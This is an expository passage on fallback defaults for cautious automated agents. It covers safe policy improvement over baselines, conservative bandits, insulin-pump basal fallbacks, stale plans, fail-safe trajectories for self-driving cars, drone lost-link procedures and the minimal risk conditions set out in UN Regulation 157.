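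Economists call preferences that follow the stricter test "twofold multiprior preferences". *Twofold Multiprior Preferences and Failures of Contingent Reasoning* attributes them to a decision maker, Alice, who knows the range of results that each option can have but can't work out how those results depend on the state of the world. For example, in an auction where the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, bidding exactly what the item is worth to you is never worse than any other bid, whatever the other bidders do. Someone with Bewley's preferences can discover this by comparing bids under each theory of the others' behaviour separately. Alice instead compares the worst result of an honest bid, winning nothing, with the best result of an overbid, getting a bargain, so she finds no reason to prefer the honest bid.

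An agent can be in Alice's position, with only ranges to compare, if one supplier gives it a range of costs for the proposal, another gives it a range for the baseline, and no model covers both. A designer may also want to hold the proposal to a stricter standard than the baseline. The twofold model allows this by letting the decision maker consider more scenarios for a new medical treatment than for the established one. But if the agent's models cover both options, comparing ranges discards information.

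The two tests agree when the baseline has the same value under every model. *Robust Policy Optimization with Baseline Guarantees* (Chow, Petrik and Ghavamzadeh, 2018) assumes that the agent knows how well the baseline performs, since a company usually has plenty of data on its own strategy. The paper offers four methods for this case. With these methods, more computation gives a better chance of finding a safe alternative to the baseline.

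### Finding an improvement in practice

When the baseline's value is uncertain, comparing the two policies within each model can be very hard to compute. Petrik and colleagues prove that their problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case efficiently. Even finding the worst model for a given policy is NP-hard, because the errors can vary separately for every state and action, which allows an enormous number of models. An agent with only ten separate models doesn't have this difficulty when it checks a proposal, because it can evaluate the proposal and the baseline under each one.

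For larger problems, they propose an approximation that treats the estimated effects of the baseline's own actions as exact. They argue that the data usually come from running the baseline, so the agent has seen those actions often, and that errors in the model tend to affect both policies similarly and cancel out.

They tested the approximation on two simulated tasks. In the first, the agent tries to move a website's customers through a grid of states that represent their satisfaction and progress through the site. The baseline is the best policy that ignores satisfaction. Across 40 runs, the approximation reliably improved on the baseline, even with little data, because it followed the baseline in states where the model was poor. An agent that treated its estimated model as accurate sometimes did much worse than the baseline. In the second task, the agent buys and sells electricity using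 a battery, and the baseline uses a simplified model of prices. The approximation did best in most cases, but this result is an average of only five runs.

The grid experiment also departs from the first justification for the approximation, because the researchers collected its data with a random policy instead of the baseline. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, call the assumption of exact knowledge very restrictive. They point out that if the baseline takes each available action at least some of the time, the approximation treats the whole model as exact and gives no protection. They also say that it is slow to compute, and that the extra safety test it needs to keep its guarantee failed every time in their experiments.

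### Falling back state by state

Laroche and colleagues propose a simpler method called baseline bootstrapping. The agent counts how often each action appears in its data for each state. If an action's count is below a threshold, the agent copies the baseline's probability of taking it. The agent gives the remaining probability to the action that looks best among those that meet the threshold.

Suppose that at 70 litres the tank's former operator kept the valve closed 50% of the time, opened it halfway 30% of the time and opened it fully 20% of the time. The records contain many examples of the first two settings but only a few of the third. The new policy still opens the valve fully 20% of the time, and it uses the better of the other two settings the remaining 80% of the time. In a state with no data, it does exactly what the operator did.

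Unlike a gate that accepts or rejects a whole policy, this approach lets the agent improve on the baseline in one state and follow it in the next. But following the baseline means continuing to take poorly understood actions as often as before. Laroche and colleagues therefore tried a variant that may take such actions less often than the baseline, but never more often. The variant did better in most of their experiments, but their proof of safety doesn't cover it.

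The proof gives little assurance at the thresholds used in the experiments. It shows that, with high probability, the new policy falls short of the baseline by at most ζ, an amount that shrinks as the threshold rises. One test environment is a 25-square grid with four actions, where no return can exceed 1. For a threshold of 20 observations and a 5% chance of failure, the formula gives a ζ of more than 100, which is too large to rule out any outcome.

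The experiments are more informative. Laroche and colleagues repeated the training 100,000 times with fresh data, both in this grid and in randomly generated environments, and measured the average return of the worst 1% of runs. In the grid, the baseline had a return of 0.4 and the best possible policy 0.6. An agent that ignored the baseline did better than it on average, but fairly often learned a catastrophic policy because an action that appeared only once or twice in the data had happened to go well. With the variant, even the worst 1% of runs averaged above the baseline. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025) builds on the same rule of leaving the baseline only in states with enough data, and uses known structure in the environment to learn more from a limited data set.

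### A budget for experiments

These methods learn from a fixed set of records. An agent that learns on the job has to try things that may turn out worse than the baseline. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, imagine a company that wants to test new versions of its website but can't afford to be more than 10% below its usual revenue at any time. If α is the permitted shortfall, $\mu_0$ the default's average reward and $m_s$ the average reward of the option chosen in round s, the company requires

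$$B_t = \sum_{s=1}^{t} \big( m_s - (1-\alpha)\,\mu_0 \big) \ge 0 \quad \text{after every round } t.$$

The sum $B_t$ is a budget. Suppose the old page earns £100 a day and the company needs an average of £90. Each day on the old page then adds £10 to the budget. If a new page might earn as little as £30, trying it for a day could use up £60, so the agent has to run the old page for six days first. The Conservative UCB algorithm tries the most promising option whenever a pessimistic estimate shows that the budget would stay at or above zero, and otherwise plays the default.

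A simpler approach is to save up a large budget at the start and then experiment freely. Wu and colleagues show that this multiplies the learner's losses relative to the best option, whereas Conservative UCB only adds to them. They also prove that some added loss is unavoidable.

A budget is looser than a unanimity gate because it permits an action that may be worse than the default, as long as past gains cover the loss. That suits revenue, but dry days don't make up for a flood. Some researchers therefore apply the constraint to every round. *Multi-Agent Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (2025) and *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) both set a minimum based on the baseline's reward in that round. These minimums still apply to average rewards. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that no learner can guarantee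 that the rewards it actually receives will never fall below the baseline's, since even a better policy can do worse by chance.

The choice between comparing within models and comparing ranges also affects how often a learner falls back. Cheng (2026), in *Reserve-Aware Contrast Certificates for Conservative Bandits with Uncertain Baselines*, ran simulations in which the agent had to earn at least 95% of the baseline's reward and didn't know exactly what the baseline earned. Each agent started with 20 past observations and then made 200 decisions. These are the shares of decisions in which it fell back on the baseline:

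| Test | Past data on varied actions | Past data on the baseline only |
|---|---|---|
| Separate ranges for proposal and baseline | 88.2% | 94.1% |
| Both compared within each model | 19.4% | 91.8% |
| Same, with past decisions re-evaluated | 0.5% | 12.1% |

With varied data, switching from separate ranges to comparison within each model raised the agent's earnings from 0.8% to 5.6% above the baseline. The agent never broke the constraint in the simulations. The last row recalculates the budget for all earlier decisions using current knowledge, so caution in the first few rounds doesn't count against the agent permanently. Cheng used simple simulated environments that matched the agent's assumptions, and the study doesn't establish that the method works when conditions drift.

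As the right-hand column shows, an agent that falls back learns about the baseline but may learn little about the alternatives, and so have to keep falling back. *Conservative Dueling Bandits* (Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee, 2026) studies an extreme case in which the agent shows a user two items, such as two chatbot answers, and learns only which one the user prefers. If it falls back by showing the baseline item twice, the user's choice is random and the agent learns nothing. Instead, the agent shows the baseline item next to the item it would learn most from. This meets the paper's safety constraint because the constraint counts only the better item of each pair. The method wouldn't work for an agent that opens a valve, because it can't offer two actions and have only the better one count.

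### Insulin pumps

In a closed-loop insulin system for type 1 diabetes, a sensor measures glucose and an algorithm adjusts the dose from an insulin pump. The pump also stores a basal rate, a preset schedule of background insulin. According to *Toward a Personalized Basal Tuner for Detecting Basal Rate Inaccuracies*, all existing closed-loop systems go back to this rate if the system fails.

In the protocol for one trial, *Assessing the effectiveness of a 3-month day-and-night home closed-loop control*, the pump returns to its preset delivery within 30 minutes of losing the sensor's readings, which limits the risk of giving too little or too much insulin. Another trial, *Assessing the efficacy, safety and utility of 6-month day-and-night automated closed-loop insulin*, applied the same rule when the controlling smartphone was out of range. If the algorithm lost contact with the pump but the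 sensor still worked, the pump could also suspend insulin when glucose was low. These systems respond to a lost signal rather than a disagreement between models, but the designer must still decide what the pump should do without an approved dose.

Doing nothing would be dangerous, because without insulin a person with type 1 diabetes can develop ketoacidosis, a life-threatening build-up of acids in the blood. *Open-source technology in the treatment of people living with diabetes mellitus*, a position paper from the Austrian Diabetes Association, says that returning to the basal rate minimises this risk. Even a deliberate pause needs a limit, because it could do harm if the sensor is wrong and glucose isn't low. The pump described in the US Food and Drug Administration's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* stops insulin when it predicts low glucose, but for no more than 120 minutes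 in any 150-minute period.

The preset rate is a very simple baseline policy that can vary with the time of day but doesn't respond to glucose. The Austrian position paper advises patients to check their glucose often while the pump is in this mode, because the pump won't correct highs or lows. The default works partly because a person takes over some of what the algorithm normally does.

### When the baseline is a poor guide

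A guarantee of doing no worse than the baseline helps little if the baseline is bad. *Toward a Personalized Basal Tuner for Detecting Basal Rate Inaccuracies* warns that a pump that falls back on a badly set basal rate may leave a patient with persistently high or low glucose. While the algorithm is working, it may compensate for the error, so the patient may not discover the error until the algorithm fails. Some systems update the rate themselves, though a baseline that the agent learns has its own problems. One pump recalculates its starting rate whenever the user changes the pod, according to a comparison by ADCES (2026), an association of diabetes educators.

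Laroche and colleagues tested how the baseline's quality affects results in randomly generated environments, using baselines that ranged from nearly random to nearly optimal. With a bad baseline, agents that ignored it did better than agents that used baseline bootstrapping, both on average and in their worst runs, until the data sets became large. With a very good baseline, only the bootstrapping methods stayed safe in the worst 1% of runs. A designer should find out how good the existing policy is before making it the default.

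A relative guarantee also lets through any policy that is slightly less harmful than a harmful baseline. One remedy is to add an absolute limit. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines improvement over a baseline with a shield, a filter that blocks actions too likely to lead to harm. The agent still needs an acceptable fallback if the shield blocks the baseline's action too.

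Even a good baseline may fail in new conditions. The basal tuner paper cites evidence that patients' insulin needs depart from the usual daily pattern in unexpected ways as often as in expected ones. The agent can also create new conditions itself. Suppose the float switch has never let the tank overflow, because it keeps the level between 40 and 80 litres, which leaves room for a sudden surge of 10 litres. With the approval of all its models, the agent fills the tank to 95 litres for tomorrow's cleaning, but the models then disagree about the next step. The agent hands the valve back to the switch, and a 10-litre surge arrives before the level has fallen. The tank overflows even though the switch works as it always has. The switch's good record covers only levels between 40 and 80 litres, so the designer has to test it from the states in which the agent might fall back on it.

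Finally, perhaps nobody knows exactly what the baseline is. Petrik and colleagues assume that the agent has the baseline policy written down, but often the policy is a person's habits. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* notes that an agent can estimate an unknown baseline from the data, but the data may leave out part of what made the baseline safe. The tank's records show when the operator opened the valve, but perhaps not that she always put out sandbags first. An agent that copied her from the records would then open the valve at the same times without putting out sandbags. The designer could learn about the sandbags by watching her work, but only before the agent replaces her.

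## Keeping the last approved plan, and how plans go stale

An agent can fall back on its own last approved plan instead of copying someone else's rule. This is the most recent plan that all its models approved, including the steps the agent hasn't carried out yet. When the models veto the next proposal, the agent carries out those remaining steps.

Every plausible model approved this plan, whereas the models may never have checked a no-op or an inherited rule like the float switch. Finishing the plan also avoids abrupt stops. A car that stops overtaking halfway may end up straddling two lanes, but the plan it was following ends with the whole car in one lane. The agent has already worked out the plan, so it can continue at once even without time to compute anything new.

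This default is also the closest to Bewley's status quo, because his decision maker turns down a new option by carrying on with previous plans. But circumstances may have changed since the models approved the plan.

### Bewley's condition for keeping an old programme

Bewley considers what happens when a decision maker with an existing programme faces a problem that he had given no chance of arising. The new problem has its own states, actions and probability distributions. To carry the old programme over, Bewley matches each new state $s'$ with an old state $f(s')$. The description of the new state must include everything in the description of the old one, but it may add details. The old programme $a$ applies to the new problem if

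$$a(f(s')) \in A'(s') \quad \text{for every new state } s',$$

where $A'(s')$ is the set of actions available in $s'$. In other words, the decision maker looks up what the programme prescribed in the matching old state and checks that he can still do it.

Suppose the tank agent's programme is to hold the valve half open when the level is 60 litres, and the inflow unexpectedly rises. The new state is "60 litres, with a higher inflow", and the matching old state is "60 litres". The valve can still open halfway, so the programme applies, but it would not if the valve had jammed. The condition therefore tests whether the agent can execute the plan, and a plan can pass even after it has become a bad idea.

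The decision maker is partly protected from a stale programme, because he drops it if some alternative is better in the new problem under every distribution. But if each alternative is worse under at least one distribution, he keeps the old programme, however bad it has become.

Bewley gives no rule for what to do when a programme doesn't apply. If a valve jams, for example, an agent can't keep its old programme, so it needs a second default.

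Bewley also offers a looser version of inertia for people who can't plan for everything in advance. At each stage, the decision maker builds a simplified model of his problem and checks his current rule of thumb against it. He keeps the rule unless another one beats it in the latest model. An agent built this way would re-examine its plan at every stage, even when nobody had proposed a change.

### How a plan goes stale

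A plan is stale when the reasons for approving it no longer hold. Suppose all the tank agent's models approved holding the valve half open, which drains 5 litres a minute and balances the inflow. Rain then raises the inflow to 9 litres a minute. The agent proposes opening the valve fully, but some models predict damage downstream, so it keeps its last approved plan. The tank now gains 4 litres a minute, and a 100-litre tank that already holds 60 litres overflows in 10 minutes.

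The float switch from the previous section would have opened the valve fully at 80 litres and prevented the overflow, though at the risk of damage downstream.

Even if the inflow stays at 5 litres a minute, the plan can go stale in other ways:

- **Resources run out.** If the water drains into an empty 100-litre basin, the basin is full after 20 minutes.
- **The agent adds a model.** A report that people are working downstream may lead the agent to consider a possibility that none of its models covered when they approved the plan.
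- **People change their minds.** The landlord wanted the tank at 60 litres for tomorrow's cleaning, but he has cancelled the cleaning and now wants it empty for a repair.
- **The plan runs out of steps.** If its last step is to close the valve after half an hour, the agent has no instructions after that, and the tank overflows 8 minutes later.

A plan that was approved as harmless under ten models is still harmless if the agent rules out five of them. But the approval can go stale if the agent readmits a model it had ruled out before the approval, since the plan may be harmful under that model. Bengio and colleagues' guardrail keeps theories according to their current probability, so a theory it has dropped can return when new evidence supports it.

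A plan can also go stale when the set of models stays the same. Suppose the gate accepts risks of up to 5%, and every model predicts that a plan will do harm in one of 100 equally likely situations. The gate approves the plan because its overall risk is 1%, before anyone knows which situation the agent will face. If the bad situation then arises, continuing is certain to do harm.

The agent can detect many of these problems by putting the rest of the plan through the gate again. If the plan passes, the agent has a fresh approval. If it fails, the models have vetoed both the new proposal and the fallback, and the agent has less time left. To prepare for this, the agent should arrange a way out while its models still agree.

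### Plans that end in a safe state

Control engineers deal with this problem in model predictive control, a method common in chemical plants. The controller plans a fixed number of steps ahead, carries out only the first, takes new measurements and plans again. A plan may look fine for all its steps but lead to a state from which no acceptable plan exists. A controller has recursive feasibility if finding an acceptable plan at one step guarantees that one exists at the next.

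The usual way to achieve this is to require every plan to end in a terminal set, a group of states in which a simple, known rule can hold the system indefinitely. Suppose the controller has a plan with actions $u_0, u_1, \dots, u_{N-1}$ that ends in a state $x_N$ in the terminal set. It carries out $u_0$. At the next step it can always use

$$u_1, \dots, u_{N-1}, \kappa(x_N),$$

where κ is the holding rule. The first N − 1 of these actions come from the old plan, so the controller already knows that they keep the system within its limits. The last one keeps the system in the terminal set. The controller therefore has a new plan of full length that also ends safely, and the same argument applies at every later step. This fallback never runs out of steps.

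The argument assumes that the system moves as predicted. If the inflow to a tank can vary, the plan must keep the level within its limits for every inflow in an assumed range. In the tank case, the inflow can reach 9 litres a minute, but the models agree only on releasing 5, so no agreed valve setting will hold the level. The designer could add a shut-off valve to the inlet, as long as the water can safely go elsewhere. Every plan could then end in a safe state with the inlet shut.

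### Fail-safe trajectories for self-driving cars

Pek and Althoff, in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, apply the same idea to self-driving cars, where the other road users are hard to predict. A trajectory is a planned path together with the speed at each point. The safety system repeats these steps many times during a journey:

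1. An ordinary planner proposes an intended trajectory, based on what other road users will most likely do.
2. The safety system computes every position that the others could reach by moving in any physically possible and legal way.
3. It finds the last point on the intended trajectory from which the car is still sure to have a way to avoid a collision.
4. From that point, it plans a fail-safe trajectory, which brakes or swerves clear of all those positions and ends in a state that the car can keep safe indefinitely.
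5. If it succeeds, the car adopts the first part of the intended trajectory followed by the fail-safe one. Otherwise, the car keeps its previous verified plan, including the emergency manoeuvre at the end.

The proof is by induction. The car starts at a standstill, and its first fail-safe plan is to stay there. At each later step, it either adopts a new verified plan or continues with the old one, so it always has a safe plan. This is a unanimity gate in which each legal behaviour of the other road users acts as a plausible model. The default is the last approved plan, but every approved plan ends safely. The car normally replaces the plan before reaching the emergency manoeuvre.

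One acceptable final state is a standstill in a safe place, which resembles a minimal risk condition. Another is following the car in front at a safe distance. If the car behind travels at speed $v$, brakes at up to $a$ and takes time δ to react, while the car in front travels at $v_b$ and brakes at up to $a_b$, this distance is

$$\Delta = \frac{v^2}{2a} - \frac{v_b^2}{2a_b} + v\delta.$$

This is the rear car's stopping distance minus the front car's, plus the distance the rear car covers before it reacts. The formula applies when the front car can brake at least as hard as the rear one. If both cars are travelling at 50 km/h, the rear car can brake at 4 metres per second squared and the front car at 5, and the reaction time is 0.3 seconds, the gap must be about 9 metres.

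Pek (2020), in *Provably Safe Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles Through Online Verification*, explains that the old plan doesn't go stale when a new one fails, because the earlier prediction covered everything that other road users could legally do, including whatever they have done since. The car also stores the plan in a separate memory, so it can continue safely even if the computer that checks new plans breaks down.

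Other designs use similar fallbacks. In *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2024), each component that can propose a driving manoeuvre must supply a fail-safe trajectory with it. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) discusses how hard a car should brake in its emergency manoeuvre. From 50 km/h, a car takes 3.5 seconds to stop at 4 metres per second squared and half as long at 8. Gentle braking is more comfortable, but the system has to predict further ahead, when other road users could be in many more places. It therefore rejects more intended trajectories, and the car drives too cautiously. The paper uses 4 metres per second squared as a compromise.

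### What the tests found

Pek and Althoff ran 127 driving experiments with a BMW. In one, they gave the car a deliberately bad planner that chose random speeds and swerved from side to side. The BMW accelerated to about 10 metres a second towards a foam dummy car, and the fail-safe trajectory stopped it just in front of the dummy.

They also recorded four drives by a human through afternoon traffic near Munich and later ran the safety system on the data, treating the driver's inputs as the intended trajectory. On the drive with the most interventions, the system made 6,157 checks. It failed to verify a new plan in 101 of them, or 1.64%, and would have fallen back on the old one. The published percentages give these reasons:

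| Reason for the fallback | Checks | Was the situation unsafe? |
|---|---|---|
| Driver too close to the car in front | 26 | Yes |
| Too much uncertainty about the surroundings | 18 | Yes |
| Pedestrian suddenly entered the road | 3 | Yes |
| Prediction left out right-of-way rules | 33 | No |
| Software failed to find a fail-safe trajectory | 14 | No |
| Car in front drove off the edge of the map | 7 | No |

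Just over half the fallbacks were unnecessary, mostly because the system accounted for behaviour that right-of-way rules forbid. The longest unnecessary fallback would have lasted 1.75 seconds and slowed the car by about 30%. A default that the agent can leave this quickly does little harm even if the gate is too strict. However, a replay can't show how other drivers would have reacted to the braking.

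In his thesis, Pek tested the requirement for a safe end state on a learning agent that chose when to change lanes on a simulated motorway. With the safety filter off, the agent crashed in nine of ten simulations, each lasting up to about 500 seconds. With it on, the agent never crashed. The comparison may overstate the filter's benefit, because an agent that trains with the filter doesn't need to learn to avoid collisions.

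Pek, Manzinger and colleagues (2020), in *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*, tested the method on critical situations recorded in city traffic. The car executed only safe trajectories, even with a planner that took no account of other road users. The method guarantees what they call legal safety, which means that the car never causes an accident as long as everyone else obeys the traffic rules. The car can still be in an accident that somebody else causes.

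Pek, Koschi and Althoff list some of the assumptions in *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles with Safety Guarantees*. They assume that other vehicles don't reverse in their lane, don't accelerate beyond a set speed, and change lanes only into one that runs in the same direction. If a driver breaks one of these rules, the system stops assuming that driver will follow it. Future plans then allow for the behaviour, but the stored plan was verified under the old assumption and may pass through a place the driver can now reach. In effect, the agent has added a model since the plan was approved. The guarantee against staleness holds only while each new prediction stays within the previous one.

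### Expiry times and ways out

An agent that manages files or bookings can't check every possible future several times a second, but its designer can still borrow from the method. The simplest rule is to give each approval an expiry time, based on how quickly things could go wrong. Suppose the tank has the new shut-off valve on its inlet, which takes a minute to close, and the inflow could jump to 9 litres a minute just after a check. With the outlet half open, a tank at 60 litres would then overflow in 10 minutes, so an approval given at that level should last at most 9 minutes, to leave time to close the inlet. At 80 litres, it should last at most 4 minutes.

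Expiry times are crude, because an approval lapses even if nothing has changed. The designer can also list conditions that void an approval early, such as an inflow above 6 litres a minute, a new plausible model or a new instruction from the landlord. If a coding agent has approval to delete a directory, the approval should lapse when anyone changes a file in it. These conditions work only if the agent can detect them. An agent managing a tank with a reliable inflow meter could keep an approval for hours, but without a meter it needs short expiry times.

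The agent also needs something to do when an approval lapses. Each plan should include a way out from every step, and the models should approve these exits along with the plan. An exit should end in a state that the agent can hold without further approval, because otherwise the exit can go stale too. Finally, the agent should keep the old plan until the models approve a new one, so that it has a fallback if they veto the replacement.

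### When a drone loses its link

Drone operators have long had to prepare plans for when nobody can approve a new one. If a drone loses its radio link to the pilot, it follows a lost-link procedure that the operator set in advance. It may circle at an agreed point until the link returns, fly home, or land. Some autopilots can also continue the mission.

Other people can plan around a fixed procedure more easily than a cleverer response. Air traffic controllers who know a drone's lost-link route can keep other aircraft away from it. A drone that worked out a slightly better route after losing contact would be harder to avoid.

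These procedures go stale when conditions change. Many small drones record where they took off and return there if the link fails, but if the pilot launched from a boat, the boat may have moved. Wind can also drain the battery before the drone gets home. A drone that flies at 12 metres a second needs 250 seconds to cover 3 kilometres in still air, but 500 seconds against a headwind of 6 metres a second. With 420 seconds of battery left, it would get home in still air but not against that headwind. It has to turn back earlier, while it is still in the safe set of its return plan.

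One lost-link procedure failed because it needed a working engine. In April 2006, a Predator B drone was patrolling the Arizona border for US Customs and Border Protection when the pilot's console locked up. According to the National Transportation Safety Board, he switched to a second console without first matching the positions of its controls, which cut off the engine's fuel. He saw that the drone was losing height but didn't know why, so he shut down the ground transmitter to trigger the lost-link procedure, which was supposed to make the drone climb to 15,000 feet and follow a set course until contact resumed. Without an engine it couldn't climb, and it crashed near Nogales. In Bewley's terms, the old programme no longer applied, and the drone had no other default for that case.

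### When today's decision becomes tomorrow's default

An agent that falls back on its last approved plan sets a new default each time it approves a plan. Economists call this an endogenous status quo. *Dynamic Collective Choice with Endogenous Status Quo* (Dziuda and Loeper, 2016) analyses people who bargain repeatedly while their preferences change, with each agreement staying in force until they reach another. They disagree more often than they would with a status quo set outside the negotiations. Under certain conditions, if they care enough about the future, they never agree, even when their preferences are very similar.

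A small example shows how this can happen. Ann and Ben own a shop that is closed on Sundays, and they can change its hours only if both agree. Opening on Sundays this year would gain each of them 1. Next year, there is a 50% chance that it would do the same and a 50% chance that it would gain Ann 1 but cost Ben 4. They make one decision this year and one next year. These are Ben's expected gains over the two years:

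| | Ben agrees to open this year | Ben refuses this year |
|---|---|---|
| Next year's default is always to close | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Next year's default is this year's decision | −0.5 | 0.5 |

If the default is always to close, Ben agrees to open, because he can refuse next year if opening would then be bad for him. If this year's decision becomes the default, Ann can veto closing next year, so Ben refuses to open, even though opening would benefit them both now. Patience makes agreement harder, because Ben would accept the change only if he cared less than half as much about next year as about this one.

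An agent's plausible models don't bargain, and a model that predicts only a plan's direct effects won't veto it for Ben's reason. But a model that also predicts the agent's later decisions might, because it may predict that conditions will change and other models will then block any attempt to leave the plan. If the designer leaves such predictions out, the agent may adopt plans it can't get out of, but if she includes them, it may refuse plans that every model rates as good for now.

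Deferring to the status quo can also prevent a society from learning whether innovations are any better, as Manski warns in *Status Quo Deference and Policy Choice under Ambiguity*. If Ben always refuses, he and Ann will never find out how many customers come on Sundays. An agreement that expires after a year would solve his problem, because the shop would close on Sundays again unless both of them voted to renew. An expiry time can do the same for an agent's plan, as long as the state the agent returns to is still safe.

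## Minimal risk conditions in automated driving

An agent whose approval has expired needs a safe state to return to. For road vehicles, engineers have settled on a standstill, which they call a minimal risk condition. Standards bodies and regulators have written rules about when and how a vehicle should enter this condition.

### The condition and the manoeuvre

The term "minimal risk condition" comes from J3016, a standard that sorts driving automation into levels. The 2021 edition, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems*, defines it as a "stable, stopped condition" to which a person or an automated driving system may bring a vehicle to reduce the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. An older version, repeated in the Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019), says only "a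 condition", which could have included a car driving slowly back to its depot.

A minimal risk condition is the state the vehicle ends up in, and the minimal risk manoeuvre is the driving that gets it there. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) describes the condition as basically where a vehicle stops and what it does while stopped. The manoeuvre can therefore be dangerous even if the condition it reaches is acceptable, and vice versa.

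J3016 uses "fallback" for the response when the system can no longer do the driving. Someone either takes over or brings the vehicle to a minimal risk condition. The level of automation determines who has to do this:

| Level | Who drives | Who performs the fallback |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | A person, perhaps with help from the system | The same person |
| 3 | The system, in limited conditions | A person who must be ready to take over on request |
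| 4 | The system, in limited conditions | The system |
| 5 | The system, wherever a person could drive | The system |

A Level 3 system may be able to stop safely by itself in some places. Connected Automated Driving's *dynamic driving task fallback*, which reproduces part of J3016, gives the example of a car that can pull onto a clear shoulder but has no automatic fallback on roads without a clear shoulder. The car is still Level 3, because Level 4 requires the system to perform the fallback every time.

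### UN Regulation No. 157 step by step

Many Level 3 cars use two defaults in sequence, first asking a person to drive and then stopping if nobody does. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), sets out this sequence for automated lane keeping systems, which drive a car along a motorway while the driver does something else. The regulation came into force in January 2021, and the United Nations treaty record lists 57 parties. It originally covered speeds up to 60 km/h, but the amendments described in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022) raised the limit to 130 km/h and added provisions on changing lanes and minimal risk manoeuvres.

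The system asks the driver to take over by issuing a transition demand. Four kinds of event trigger one:

- The car is approaching a point where the system knows it can't continue, such as its motorway exit.
- Something unexpected comes up, such as roadworks or missing lane markings.
- The system detects a fault that affects its operation.
- The driver leaves the seat for more than a second, unfastens the seat belt, or seems unavailable and doesn't react to a warning within 15 seconds.

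The sequence then runs as follows:

1. The system alerts the driver and carries on driving. It may slow down, but it doesn't normally stop. UNECE also requires the car to switch off any built-in screen that the driver was using for something else.
2. Within 4 seconds, it makes the warning more insistent.
3. If the driver still hasn't taken over, it may begin the minimal risk manoeuvre, but no sooner than 10 seconds after the demand. After a severe fault it may begin at once.
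4. It turns on the hazard lights and slows down, normally within its lane and at no more than about 4 metres per second squared. The driver can still take over.
5. Once the car is at a standstill, the system switches itself off. The hazard lights stay on, and the car doesn't move again without manual input.

The driver therefore has at least ten seconds, plus the time the car takes to stop, unless there is a severe fault. Whether someone who has been watching a film can take over safely in that time is a separate question. If the car holds its speed for ten seconds and then brakes at 4 metres per second squared, it covers these distances:

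| Speed | Before braking | While braking | Total | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 167 m | 35 m | about 200 m | 14 s |
| 130 km/h | 361 m | 163 m | about 520 m | 19 s |

For a planned event such as an exit, the system must issue the demand early enough that it can still stop before the event if the driver never responds. At 130 km/h, it must issue the demand at least 520 metres before the exit. This is the same safe-set check as in the tank case, where the agent acts while its default still works.

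The regulation can't require the same for an unforeseen event. If a car travelling at 130 km/h detects that the lane markings end 200 metres ahead, it reaches that point in 5.5 seconds, before the driver's ten seconds are up. The system then has to drive through, slow down or brake hard on its own. The sequence works only if the system can still drive for a while after detecting a reason to stop driving.

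### Choosing where to stop

Even the simplest emergency stop requires the agent to brake, so it is not a no-op. The best stop depends on where the vehicle is and what it can still do.

ISO 23793-1 (ISO, 2024) classifies minimal risk manoeuvres by type. Type 1 is a straight stop, in which the vehicle brakes without following the lane. Type 2 is an in-lane stop, in which the vehicle also steers to stay between the markings. Type 3 ends on the road shoulder. In August 2024, ISO registered a project for a second part of the standard, on shoulder stops.

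A straight stop needs the least equipment and keeps the car in its lane on a straight road, but on a bend it can take the car out of its lane. On the motorway bend from the earlier example, which has a radius of one kilometre, a car travelling at 30 metres a second needs about 113 metres to stop when braking at 4 metres per second squared. If it goes straight, it ends up more than 6 metres to one side of its original path, well outside a 3.5-metre lane.

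*Minimal risk condition*, an entry in the automated driving vocabulary of BSI, the British standards body, gives two examples of how the right way to stop depends on the situation. On a highway, a car with a minor sensor fault might move to the hard shoulder, stop gently and turn on its hazard lights. A slow shuttle in a city might stop immediately if its forward lidar, a laser sensor, is damaged.

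The trade-off is between the risk of getting to a stopping place and the risk of standing there. Suppose the chance of a collision, per 100,000 stops, is as follows, with half an hour until help arrives:

| Stop | During the manoeuvre | While standing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the lane | 1 | 50 | 51 |
| On the shoulder, side sensor working | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| On the shoulder, side sensor damaged | 100 | 5 | 105 |

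Stopping on the shoulder is much safer than stopping in the lane if the side sensor works, but less safe if it doesn't. If help came in three minutes, the standing risks would fall to a tenth of their current level, and stopping in the lane would be slightly safer even with a working sensor.

If some of the car's plausible models predict that the sensor works and others predict that it doesn't, they also disagree about the default. The car still has to stop somewhere, so the designer needs to decide beforehand how it will choose. She might have it pick the stop with the lowest worst-case risk across the models, which here means stopping in the lane. The choice may also change during the manoeuvre, and ISO's standard covers switching from one type of manoeuvre to another.

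The standard doesn't specify when a manoeuvre should start. ISO explains that too many situations can trigger one and that the industry has no agreed way to classify them. A manufacturer that follows the standard's requirements for stopping still has to decide which doubts should make the car stop.

### The new UN regulation

Regulation No. 157 covers a narrow kind of system, but a broader regulation is pending. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported in June 2026 that a UN forum had approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. On 30 July, the United Nations (2026) sent the draft, provisionally numbered 185, to the countries in the relevant agreement. It will take effect in late January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object within six months. Even then, each country will decide whether to allow driverless cars,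 according to electrive's *UNECE adopts regulatory framework for fully autonomous vehicles* (2026).

The new draft replaces "minimal risk condition" with "mitigated risk condition", a more modest term. Regulation No. 157 contains numbers that a tester can check with a stopwatch. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a collection of reports on the negotiations, records that the new draft relies less on strict tests with pass marks and more on monitoring after approval and the manufacturer's safety case, a documented argument that the vehicle is safe. Designers still have to specify the fallback before deployment, but they have more freedom in choosing it and have to give more justification for their choice.

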